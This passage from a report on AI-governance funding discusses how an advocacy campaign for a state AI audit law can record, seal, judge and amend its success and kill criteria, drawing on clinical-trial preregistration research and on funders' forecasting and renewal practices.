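The funder could also keep $50,000 in reserve in case an opportunity arises just after the campaign closes. The money would pay one former staff member to answer legislators' questions during the 2029 session, but only if one chamber had passed an audit bill by the end of 2028. The reserve would need its own fixed end date, 31 May 2029, because otherwise it could be used to continue the campaign without asking the board.

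## Recording, judging and changing the criteria

Two years is long enough for people to forget what they agreed. In February 2028 the audit campaign's director may remember the kill criterion as "no serious prospect of a bill", while the funder remembers it as "no bill". A written record would settle the disagreement if nobody had edited it since.

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other things, and researchers who choose which to emphasise after seeing the data can often find something that improved. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before the trial starts, the researchers publicly register the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked (the *primary outcome*) and the others they will report (the *secondary outcomes*).

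### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

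Some evidence suggests that registration contributed to the fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, so almost half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the fall was not due to more trials comparing new drugs with existing ones.

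But registration probably explains only part of the fall. Around 2000, ordinary care for heart patients also improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened. Those researchers registered before publishing their results but after planning their trials. The 8% is also low for large trials in general. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

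### Switched outcomes

Researchers can also register one outcome and report another. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the plan its researchers had written before it began. Outcomes that the researchers had changed counted as correctly reported if they declared the change. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

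The 87% includes discrepancies in minor outcomes. For primary outcomes alone, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) puts the share of studies with a discrepancy at 29% to 37%. Some of these discrepancies were disclosed.

Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

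Few editors or reviewers compare a paper with its preregistration. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* (Syed, 2025) examined 201 preregistered articles whose journals had published the reviews. An editor or reviewer had opened the preregistration for 14% of the articles and clearly compared it with the paper for 10%. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed reviewers and found that about a third had looked at a trial's registration in the past two years. Among those who found a discrepancy, 88.8% mentioned it in their comments.

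Giving reviewers a sheet that listed each study's registered primary outcome made no real difference in a randomised trial at 13 medical journals (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022). Among the papers the journals accepted, 40% matched a clear registered outcome with the sheet and 38% without it. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a stronger remedy, in which 21 manuscripts each got a reviewer whose only job was to look for discrepancies. The manuscripts' authors dealt with most of the points these reviewers raised. This was a small feasibility study with no comparison group, but it suggests that reviewers need responsibility for checking as well as the information.

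The registered text must also be detailed. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. It found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. It did find signs of a reduction when researchers had also written a detailed analysis plan. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found no sign that preregistration had prevented p-hacking.

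A record helps only if someone checks it. Goldacre's team checked carefully, but most of their corrections never appeared because the journals could ignore them. The audit campaign therefore needs criteria specific enough to check and a checker whose verdict controls the money.

### Four places to keep the criteria

The campaign could keep its criteria in a private file, give them to its board, give them to the funder, or publish them.

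| Where | Who could notice a quiet change | What opponents learn | Effect on allies | Lobbying plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private file | Staff only | Nothing, unless they get the file through a court case | None | Mostly safe |
| Board | Board members who keep their own copy | Little | Small | Mostly safe |
| Funder | A funder who keeps the original | Little | Small, unless they share the funder | Safe if the criteria leave out names |
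| Public | Anyone who looks | When to stall | They see the odds and the exits | Exposed if the criteria mention them |

A private file is the weakest option, because the people it is supposed to bind can change it. It may also not stay private. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that the head of another, the Midas Project, complained that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. OpenAI answered that it was gathering evidence for its lawsuit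 with Elon Musk and was not suing Encode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a campaign should assume that an opponent may one day read its files, including those its board and funder hold.

Giving the criteria to the board is a little better than keeping them in a private file, but the board approved the plan and usually likes the director. Giving them to the funder is better still because the funder controls the money. However, a funder that wants its grant to look good can agree with the director to soften a criterion without anyone else knowing.

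Publication would prevent that, but it could help opponents. If the industry's lobbyists know that the campaign will close unless a committee approves the bill by 15 April 2028, they can end the campaign without defeating the bill, by persuading the chair to put off the vote for two weeks. Publishing the February date would reveal less, since every lobbyist already knows when the legislature stops accepting bills.

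*Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) found that insurgent violence in Afghanistan fell sharply when Afghan forces took over security from foreign troops, then surged once those troops had physically left. The paper argues that the insurgents held back to make the withdrawal easier. Lobbying is very different from war, but an opponent who knows when a campaign will end has a similar reason to wait.

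Research on negotiation seems to point the other way. Moore (2004) argues in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* that negotiators can gain by revealing when their time runs out. However, Esade's *Tik tok tactics* explains that everyone in a negotiation loses if they fail to agree by the final deadline. The industry loses nothing if the audit campaign runs out of time, but the bill's sponsor does lose something, so telling her the date might make her hurry.

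Opponents can also run short of money while they wait. Leading the Future, a political action committee that began with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

Allies may lose heart if they read that the campaign gives itself a one-in-ten chance of success. Some would move their staff to other work, which might be the right decision for them. It is hard to justify hiding the odds from groups that are spending their own money. Advocacy groups are more willing to publish a target date than their odds of success. *Our Plan*, from the new American group Irreplaceable, sets out a step for each year, ending with binding rules for large AI companies by 1 January 2030. It has no failure criterion or stopping rule, though supporters probably find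 that kind of plan more inspiring.

Lobbying plans are easier to protect because the criteria rarely have to include them. Staff can keep legislators' names and any notes about them in a separate file, as they do with the list from the premortem.

### A sealed copy, opened later

The campaign can avoid most of these risks by registering the text privately now and publishing it later. On the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where researchers register their plans, a registration is a frozen copy that nobody can edit or delete. According to the site's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, the owner can keep it private for up to four years, and basic details remain if the owner withdraws it. Outsiders who look for a private registration see only a "page not found" message, as *Addressing Fear of Scooping on OSF Preregistrations* explains, but the owner can send a view-only link to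 chosen readers, such as the funder. The text becomes public on a date the owner chose in advance. The site also time-stamps any update and highlights what changed, according to the *OSF Dictionary*.

The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* says that OSF project workspaces will become read-only after 19 February 2027, but preregistration will continue. Because the OSF is for research, the campaign should ask whether it accepts lobbying plans. If it doesn't, a law firm could hold the plan instead.

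A campaign could seal both a strict and a lenient version of its criteria, then reveal whichever suited the result. Something similar happens in medicine even without sealing. For one trial, Goldacre's team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol. To rule out a second version, the campaign should announce on the first day that it has sealed only one text, and say who holds it and when it will be opened. It can also publish the file's *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents. Anyone can recalculate the code when the text is released, and it will not match if even one word has changed.

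The audit campaign could sensibly publish its general aim and end date on 1 January 2027 and seal everything else until 31 January 2029. The success criterion should be sealed because it describes the weakest law that the campaign would count as a win, which would be useful information for an industry negotiator. The sealed text should be unsealed on the chosen date even if the funder has renewed the campaign, since a new term needs new criteria anyway.

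### Who decides whether a criterion was met

The uninvolved person who controls the release of the money should also be the judge. Executives gained little from rules they set themselves, and a funder's staff have a similar conflict of interest when they score their own forecasts. The grant agreement should name the judge and a substitute before the work starts. It should also set a fee for the judge that does not depend on the verdict.

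Goldacre's team had a good procedure for hard cases. One researcher went through each trial, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague then repeated it. They published their working so that the trials' authors and the journals could challenge it. They know of two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. The audit campaign has far fewer criteria, so the judge and the substitute could reach their verdicts separately and write down their reasons. If they disagreed about a kill criterion, a third person, also named in advance, would decide.

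AI can do some of the reading. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares a study's registration with the finished paper. The user chooses what to compare, the software finds the relevant passages, and an AI model assesses whether they are consistent. The tool shows the exact text behind each assessment so that the user can check it. The researchers advise against just giving both documents to a chatbot, partly because its answer can change with the wording of the request. In the last week of the session, when a long bill may change several times in a day, the judge could use a similar tool to find the relevant clauses and then read them, but should still decide the verdict.

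### Wording that two strangers would read alike

People with the same documents can still disagree about what a criterion means. In one of the 67 trials, the researchers had planned to report how many patients were free of the hepatitis C virus at week 4. The *New England Journal* insisted that the paper did report this result. Its editors were looking at the result from the fourth week of treatment, but the plan meant the fourth week after treatment ended.

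The audit campaign has a criterion with the same weakness. One of its tripwires reads:

*If at any time before 31 May 2028 the bill loses its audit requirement, the board meets within two days to decide whether to oppose it.*

"Loses" is clear if someone deletes the whole section. But a legislator who wants to weaken the bill quietly will probably keep the word "audit" and change what it means. The new text might let a developer's own staff carry out the audit, or allow a state agency to require audits without obliging it to. The director, who has spent a year on the bill, might honestly feel that the requirement had survived. A better version would be:

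*The tripwire is met on the first day before 31 May 2028 when the latest text of the bill on the legislature's website no longer requires every AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million to have an audit at least once every 12 months, starting by 1 January 2031, by an auditor with no financial interest in the developer. A power to require audits is not a requirement. An amendment counts once a committee or chamber has adopted it, not when someone proposes it. If the judge and the substitute disagree, the tripwire is met. The board then meets within two days to decide whether to oppose the bill.*

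This version is longer and duller, but a stranger could apply it using the legislature's website. It also covers disagreements over whether a criterion has been met. The tripwire leads only to a meeting, so it makes sense to hold one whenever there is doubt. For the success criterion, doubt should count against the campaign, because its staff will look for a reading under which they won.

The campaign can test the wording before it seals the text. It could show the rewritten tripwire to two people who have never heard of the campaign and ask them separately whether the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and each of a few invented amendments would meet it. If they disagree about any of them, the wording needs more work. Irreplaceable's goal of "binding regulations on Big AI" would probably fail this test, because one reader might count a law that only requires companies to publish safety plans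 and another might not.

### When a criterion may change

The reporting standard that Goldacre's team applied allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the change and give their reasons. Some editors thought the team objected to any change of plan, and those at *Annals of Internal Medicine* protested that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But the team itself added two measures at the end of its study and said that they were not in the original plan.

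A campaign can legitimately change a criterion when it has learned something new about the world, but it must record the change before it knows the result, and keep the old text. Suppose the legislature announces in September 2027 that committees may consider bills until 20 May 2028, several weeks later than usual. The campaign can then reasonably move its committee deadline from 15 April to 20 May, because the news came from outside and the campaign would have wanted the same change whether it was doing well or badly.

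Suppose it is 10 April 2028, the committee has not voted, and the chair says she will "probably" hold a vote in early May. Carrying on may be right, but the director should ask for an exception, not an amendment. An exception leaves the wording unchanged, so the record will show that the campaign met its kill criterion and that the judge let it continue anyway. Amending the date would make it look as if the campaign had never met the criterion. When ARPA-E's projects moved from red to yellow, the agency's reviewers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from changed milestones. They could have checked if the agency had scored each project against both the old and the new milestones.

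The condition "before it knows the result" is harder to apply in politics than in medicine. Researchers can often avoid seeing a trial's data until the trial ends, but campaign staff see events as they happen. By January 2028 they will have a good idea whether anyone is going to introduce the bill. The campaign should therefore set a last day for amending each criterion. For the February criterion, this could be 31 October 2027, the day before the tripwire for finding a sponsor. Some useful information will arrive after that date, but the director can still ask for an exception.

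Congress could easily give the campaign a reason to amend its success criterion. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's top strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", and that the company's president helps fund a political action committee that wants federal law to override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a law in 2027, the governor could still sign an audit law, which would meet the campaign's success criterion even though the state could not enforce it. The campaign's tripwire would already have brought the board and funder together, and they could amend the criterion to require that no federal law prevents the state from enforcing the audits. This change would make success harder to claim, so there would be less reason to suspect their motive for making it.

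### ARIA's change of plan

In November 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, changed its Safeguarded AI programme because AI had progressed faster than expected. The programme develops mathematical tools for checking that AI systems are safe, and does no lobbying. Its staff can measure AI progress far more easily than a campaign can measure legislators' attitudes.

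ARIA had been running a competition to fund a team that would develop the AI capabilities its tools needed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview the agency published, programme director David Dalrymple says every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected when it came out. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same pattern across the last four or five models. He now expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's money. Shortly before applications closed, the agency cancelled the competition and decided to make the tools useful for a wider range of problems.

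ARIA's change mostly meets the test for legitimacy. ARIA was responding to new information about the world, supported by outside measurements. It acted before choosing any winners and explained its decision publicly. It also gave up part of the programme, which a director who only wanted to look successful would be less likely to do.

But the decision seems to have depended on a chance conversation. Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably not choose any of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that he could. He mentions no preset condition that would have prompted him to consider stopping. A tripwire could have done so, for example by requiring a review if METR's results were well above the programme's forecast a month before applications opened. It might also have saved applicants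 some work.

A project team in this field could excuse almost any change of plan by saying that AI moved faster than expected, so the news has to bear on the criterion that changes. It did at ARIA, because the competition would have paid for something that Dalrymple now expected other developers to produce anyway. In the audit campaign, a leap in AI capabilities might justify changing what the auditors have to check, but it would not justify giving the campaign longer to find a sponsor.

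## What funders of AI governance ask for and check

ARIA cancelled its competition without any written condition for doing so. Private funders of AI governance also write down some expectations before they pay, but mostly as forecasts and plans, which don't commit anyone to stopping. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published detailed figures on its forecasts in 2022.

### Forecasts attached to grants

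When Open Philanthropy's staff recommended a grant, their internal write-up had an optional section for predictions. As Prieto (2022) explains in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, each prediction was supposed to include an outcome, a probability and preferably a calendar date. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018. Open Philanthropy's staff later marked each prediction true, false or "not assessed", usually when the grant came up for renewal.

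By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 of these had come due. Staff had marked 743 true or false and 115 "not assessed". The other 487 were overdue.

Open Philanthropy measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. Each prediction's score is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all their predictions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

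Suppose the programme officer behind the audit campaign's grant made these four forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the eleven committee members support an audit requirement by 30 June 2027. | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| A majority-party committee member agrees in writing to introduce the bill by 1 November 2027. | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A majority-party member has introduced the bill by 1 February 2028. | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
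| The governor signs an audit law by 31 December 2028. | 10% | No | 0.01 |

Her average Brier score is 0.27, slightly worse than if she had said 50% every time, and three-quarters of the total comes from one confident mistake. Her best score is for the law that the campaign failed to pass. The score measures how well she predicted, so a failed project can improve it if she predicted the failure.

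### Good calibration, weak discrimination

Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, a little better than 0.25. For comparison, Prieto cites a score of 0.21 for untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, though they answered different questions.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated overall. The clear exception was predictions above 90%. There were just eight of these, and only slightly more than half came true. Events to which staff gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time. That gap may be due to chance, but it matters for political campaigns because their main goal often has a probability in this range. If a funder gives a campaign a 6% chance of success and the true chance is 12%, the campaign is worth about twice what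 the funder thinks, and the funder may stop it too soon.

Calibration alone doesn't help a funder choose between grants. About half of the scored predictions came true, so someone who said 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated and no use at all. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't, a quality called *resolution*. In slides for a workshop, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto splits the score into its parts:

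Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The last term is the score from always stating the overall success rate, here about 50%. Resolution here could range from 0 to 0.25, so 0.037 is low. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting predictions into two equal groups, if 69% of the first group and 31% of the second came true. This is better than chance, but a funder who stopped every project in the second group would stop many that would have succeeded.

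Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, but need to do research to achieve good resolution. Staff typically spent seconds or minutes on a prediction. More time might have improved their scores, but Prieto wasn't sure it would be worthwhile. According to the slides, accuracy also did not seem to be improving over time.

### How far to trust the figures

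The people who made the predictions usually scored them too. They could have chosen easy questions or scored themselves generously, perhaps without realising it. Some of the predictions made this easy. One gave an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" the grant. The forecaster could help bring that about by recommending renewal. Another was that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work was "very good".

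The 487 overdue predictions could also change the result. Many belonged to active grants, so they may differ from the scored ones in ways nobody has measured. If the overdue predictions averaged a score of 0.30, Open Philanthropy's advantage over always predicting 50% would disappear.

The figures are even weaker evidence about AI governance, because they cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including vaccine trials and hen welfare. Scores differed between causes, and a quarter of the causes did no better than chance, but Prieto doesn't name them in the summary. About half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less. Longer forecasts were about as accurate, but staff may have made them only when the question was easy, so this doesn't show that they could predict whether a law would pass four years later.

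The practice has continued since 2022. Coefficient Giving says its own grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions about grants, although on 30 March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for other people's forecasting work.

### Why a forecast is not a kill criterion

A forecast has a state and a date, like a kill criterion, but it doesn't specify what staff will do about the result. If they gave a milestone a 70% chance, they expected a miss three times in ten. When the grantee does miss it, they can't tell from the forecast alone whether to end the grant, review it or carry on. According to the slides, some of Open Philanthropy's staff saw little value in writing predictions, partly because the predictions were disconnected from decisions. The officer in the example could also make a very accurate forecast of something unimportant, such as the number of newsletters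 the campaign will send.

A single probability is too little information for a stopping decision, even with a consequence attached. In the earlier arithmetic, strong campaigns reached a milestone 80% of the time and weak ones 30%, so a funder who thought the two kinds equally likely would forecast 55%. The funder would also forecast 55% for a milestone that strong and weak campaigns each reached 55% of the time, but missing that one would give no evidence about whether the campaign was strong. The funder therefore needs to write down both the chance of reaching the milestone if the campaign is strong and the chance if it is weak.

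Funders also have a reason to keep forecasts separate from stopping criteria. Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, because staff chose and scored their own predictions. If a false prediction could end a grant, an officer who liked the grantee would have a reason to predict only things that were nearly certain. The officer can forecast honestly if the forecasts are used only for learning and somebody else judges whether the stopping criteria have been met.

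Having outsiders write and score the forecasts would reduce bias, but Prieto saw several problems. The grants involve confidential information, outsiders would lack the background to understand detailed predictions, and demanding scorers could strain relations with grantees. GiveWell (2024), which recommends grants in global health, tried a partial solution. It posted some of its forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus and offered $2,250 in prizes for useful comments. The audit campaign's funder couldn't safely do the same, because the industry's lobbyists could read the odds.

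### What the application forms ask

Most applicants never see a funder's forecasts. They see its forms, which show what it expects them to have thought about.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six criteria: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Under project risks, Coefficient Giving asked whether the applicant had identified "significant potential failure modes and downside risks", and wanted the important risks rather than a list of every possible one. A team that had held a premortem and voted on the results would have a good answer.

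However, the first stage concentrated on the theory of change, track record and strategic judgement, and the funder suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on it. The full proposal, which the funder expected to take two to six hours, focused more on the risks. None of the six criteria covered what result would count as failure or would make applicants stop.

A one-hour form is a poor place for such a question anyway. Drafting the audit campaign's criteria would take days, and most applicants would waste that time because they won't get a grant. It would be better to ask after the full proposal, when Coefficient Giving's staff talk to the applicant and help develop the plan and budget. By then the funder is seriously interested but hasn't yet paid, so it can still insist on an answer.

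The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its earlier form for charities, *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, asked for a "plan for impact" in one to three sentences and a longer attachment about the organisation. It also asked how confident applicants were, preferably as a percentage, that they would spend the money as planned. A group planning to spend $500,000 on lobbying could therefore answer 95% even if it had no idea whether the lobbying would work.

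Two other questions on that form were more revealing. They asked which funders had turned the applicant down and why, and whether any past supporter had declined to support the new work. A past funder has seen the group's results, so its decision to leave is useful evidence, although MacArthur's exit shows that funders also leave for reasons unrelated to a grantee's work.

*Grant applications and grand narratives* reports that in 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals and new organisations, asked applicants for their project's goal and "how will you know if you've achieved it". A proper answer to that is a success criterion. The post's author, who had applied to several funders, disliked the full question because it also asked about the project's impact on the world. It seemed to call for a grand story about reducing the risk of human extinction, when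 the author wanted to do something narrow, such as giving vegans nutrition tests to see whether they had a problem.

That complaint also applies to AI policy. "We will reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" is a reason to care about the audit campaign, but nobody can check it on 31 December 2028. A form could ask separately what the project itself will have achieved by its end date and why that would matter.

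A short application form can be reasonable. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, the application page for the Long-Term Future Fund, offers grants from $1,000 to $500,000 and says an application takes less than an hour. A long list of criteria would take more effort than it saved for a $5,000 grant, but one success criterion and one dated stopping criterion would add little work for a $500,000 grant.

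### What funders check afterwards

An answer on a form matters more if someone later compares it with what happened. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it generally "does not track grantee activity after a grant", and it requires no reports, though the organisation that pays out the money may ask for some. SFF says it uses hits-based giving, but a funder using that approach still has to count its hits and misses to learn whether it is choosing well.

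SFF does have an unusual check on some of the people who choose its grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 "Speculators", who can recommend quick grants from budgets that SFF sets for them. In the fund's example, a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving her $150,000. Tallinn's advisors in the next main round then judge how valuable the grant was. If they think it was worth as much as $33,000 spent on the best opportunity in the round, and Tallinn has set aside enough money to multiply every such value by three, Alice's budget rises by $99,000, to $249,000. With a multiplier of one, she would end up with $183,000, less than she started with. If Alice is also an advisor in that round, SFF leaves out her own valuations.

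Unlike Open Philanthropy's forecasts, this arrangement has other people judge the grant and attaches a consequence to their verdict. But they judge whether the grant was a good idea, perhaps only months after it was made. For a campaign that needs two years to pass a law, the advisors would mostly be judging its prospects. SFF points out that a Speculator who wants a larger budget has an incentive to recommend whatever the next advisors will like. If those advisors are mistakenly enthusiastic about audits, they will reward Alice for making the same mistake.

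Funders have also reviewed their grants in more general terms. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a manager of the fund guesses that it has had a fairly positive impact overall and calls a number of its grants "great". The manager was well placed to know, but a general judgement doesn't show whether each grantee did what it promised. ORS Impact's evaluation of MacArthur's nuclear programme compared the programme as a whole with what it had promised, which is why outsiders could argue about whether MacArthur drew the right conclusion.

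AI governance groups can meet their interim goals without anyone knowing whether the world is safer. According to a description for donors of the Long-Term Future Fund, on the listings site Granted AI, there is "no robust way of knowing" whether such successes improve the long-term future. The interim goals are still worth checking. A funder can easily find out whether anyone introduced an audit bill, for example, even though it may never learn whether the resulting law prevented a disaster.

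### Is the bar for advocacy too high?

Some advocates think funders hold them to a harder standard than researchers. Jason Green-Lowe made part of this case in 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits until it ran out of money. He argued that a funder who pays for a research paper can expect to see it within months, whereas Congress may do nothing for years however well advocates work. His group therefore set no deadline for getting a law passed and tried instead to make Congress familiar with its proposals and take them seriously, so that they would be ready if a disaster or a popular movement made legislators want to act.

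A funder who compares finished papers with passed laws will always find research more reliable than advocacy, because a finished paper is an activity and a law is a final outcome. It would be fairer to compare intermediate outcomes, such as whether officials used the paper and whether legislators came to support the bill.

But Green-Lowe's position also has a weakness, because a group that won't name a date for its law can't miss it and can always say that Congress wasn't ready. His actual aim is testable, though. If the group wants congressional staff to understand its proposals, it can use bellwether interviews in January and again in December to find out which AI policies they know about. It could then set a failure criterion for awareness, even if it couldn't set one for the law.

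Advocates also complain that funders don't say what results they want. Some would like funders to publish scoring rubrics with points for each criterion, and to explain in writing whenever they overrule the total score. This request is compatible with the complaint about quick results if the rubric scores changes in legislators' positions as well as meetings and articles, since a rubric would otherwise probably reward things that are easy to count. One grantmaker objected that advocates would respond to targets by holding hundreds of worthless meetings. That is a good argument against counting meetings, but a weaker one against telling a group what would persuade the funder to renew its grant.

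Funders have reasons for being stricter with advocacy. When Open Philanthropy declined to fund the Center for AI Policy in 2025, it said its bar for 501(c)(4) groups was especially high because gifts to them are more sensitive and get worse tax treatment, so fewer donors will make them. It also said that other groups were doing strong work and that it doubted the center's political skills. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried instead that groups in Washington would blur their warnings about catastrophe to gain influence.

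A more general reason is that campaigns can backfire. A bad research paper usually goes unread, but a bad campaign can turn a committee chair against audits for years or help pass a law that blocks a better one. The risk of harm raises the stopping threshold, so a higher bar for advocacy can be correct. The same reasoning would require a higher bar for research that could do harm, such as a widely read report that recommends a bad law.

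Funders' published criteria do not clearly show how far they favour research over advocacy. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals named six subjects and gave audits of AI companies as an example under one of them. A project to design an audit system would have fitted easily. Campaigning for a law to require audits was not among the six, though the funder said it would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects. SFF's earlier form warned organisations without 501(c)(3) charity status, or a foreign equivalent, that there was a good chance it would reject them because the grant would be difficult to make. That would have discouraged the audit campaign, which is a 501(c)(4). These rules make it harder for lobbying groups to find money, but some of the difficulty comes from tax law, and funders can also support advocacy outside open calls.

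Open Philanthropy's doubts about the Center for AI Policy's skills are separate from its bar for advocacy in general, so it may have been right about one and wrong about the other. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it was right to reject the group, because the letter gave no measure of how far the group fell short. They also can't easily check some of the group's best evidence. Green-Lowe said three congressional offices had accepted the group's edits to their bills, but that naming the offices would breach Washington's norms. A judge who had promised confidentiality could have called those offices and told the funder whether the claim was true.

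### Renewal as an unstated sunset rule

Funders in this field rarely need a kill criterion to stop paying, because their grants are short. Coefficient Giving's call said that a first grant would typically last one or two years, after which the funder would consider renewing it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires past grantees to apply again, warns them that earlier funding doesn't guarantee more, and changes its application reviewers each round.

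This works much like a sunset rule, because the funding stops by default. SFF's reviewers also change, so they resemble the new decision makers who did best in the experiments on escalation. At Open Philanthropy, by contrast, the person who had recommended a grant typically also investigated its renewal and scored the original predictions, so they were judging a project they had chosen.

A short grant differs from a proper sunset rule in several ways. It ends one funder's support, but the project may continue with other funding. The grantee may not know what the renewal decision will depend on. And if staff expect renewal, as the forecaster who put it at 80% did, they will hire and plan as though the funding will continue. Coefficient Giving's criteria allowed for an early "top up" if a project showed clear success before its first grant ended, but mentioned nothing similar for clear signs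 of failure, so a group in trouble after six months could still spend the rest of its grant.

When funding ends, the group may learn little from it. SFF gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for funding, and Coefficient Giving said it would usually give none on first-stage applications. A group refused without feedback can't tell whether the funder thought its project had failed, preferred another project or had run out of money, so its staff will probably choose the explanation that lets them continue.

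A funder's calendar can also conflict with a campaign's. SFF's main round in 2026 had a deadline of 22 April, with decisions due in September. If the audit campaign relied on a funder with the same calendar in 2028, it would have to apply a week after its own deadline for a committee vote and more than five weeks before the end of the session. Its staff would be writing about the campaign's prospects when they should be working on the bill, and the reviewers would need an update in June to know what had happened.

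A funder can turn a short grant into a real sunset rule by adding a few sentences to the grant letter. For the audit campaign, the letter would give the planned end date and renewal vote, and commit the board to comparing the results with the sealed criteria. The funder could also promise that, if the board votes against renewal, it will explain in one paragraph whether the campaign missed its criteria or the board found a better use for the money.

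## What AI advocacy and policy organisations have committed to

The Center for AI Policy, Jason Green-Lowe's lobbying group, set out in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, but it had no target date. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money, and people who knew it well still disagree about whether it deserved to close.

### Two years of lobbying Congress

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023, according to Green-Lowe. Much of this team left soon after the group made its first professional hires that winter. The group averaged about six full-time staff and didn't reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. Its main proposal was a law that would require developers of the most advanced models to hire private auditors and let a small government office block a model after an unsatisfactory audit. The group published a full draft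 in April 2024 and, a year later, a version meant to appeal more to Republicans.

In his 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional staff, 20 events, 46 press appearances and 14 research papers. He called these "outputs" and listed "outcomes" separately. Three congressional offices had accepted edits to their draft bills. His group had endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors had quoted it in their press releases. Several offices had also invited it to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills, and it had submitted fifteen.

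Some of these outcomes are weaker evidence than others. The group could endorse a bill without anyone's agreement, so an endorsement is an activity rather than an outcome. A quotation in a press release needs the sponsor's consent but little else from them. The accepted edits are the best evidence, because an office changed its own bill. None of the edited bills passed, which Green-Lowe attributes to a historically unproductive Congress.

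That explanation is only partly convincing. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the group's closing newsletter, Kraus lists eight bills that the group had endorsed but Congress had not passed. He also lists several AI measures that did pass, some of them in the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Yet Green-Lowe mentions proposals only for the 2026 defence bill, which came too late for the group.

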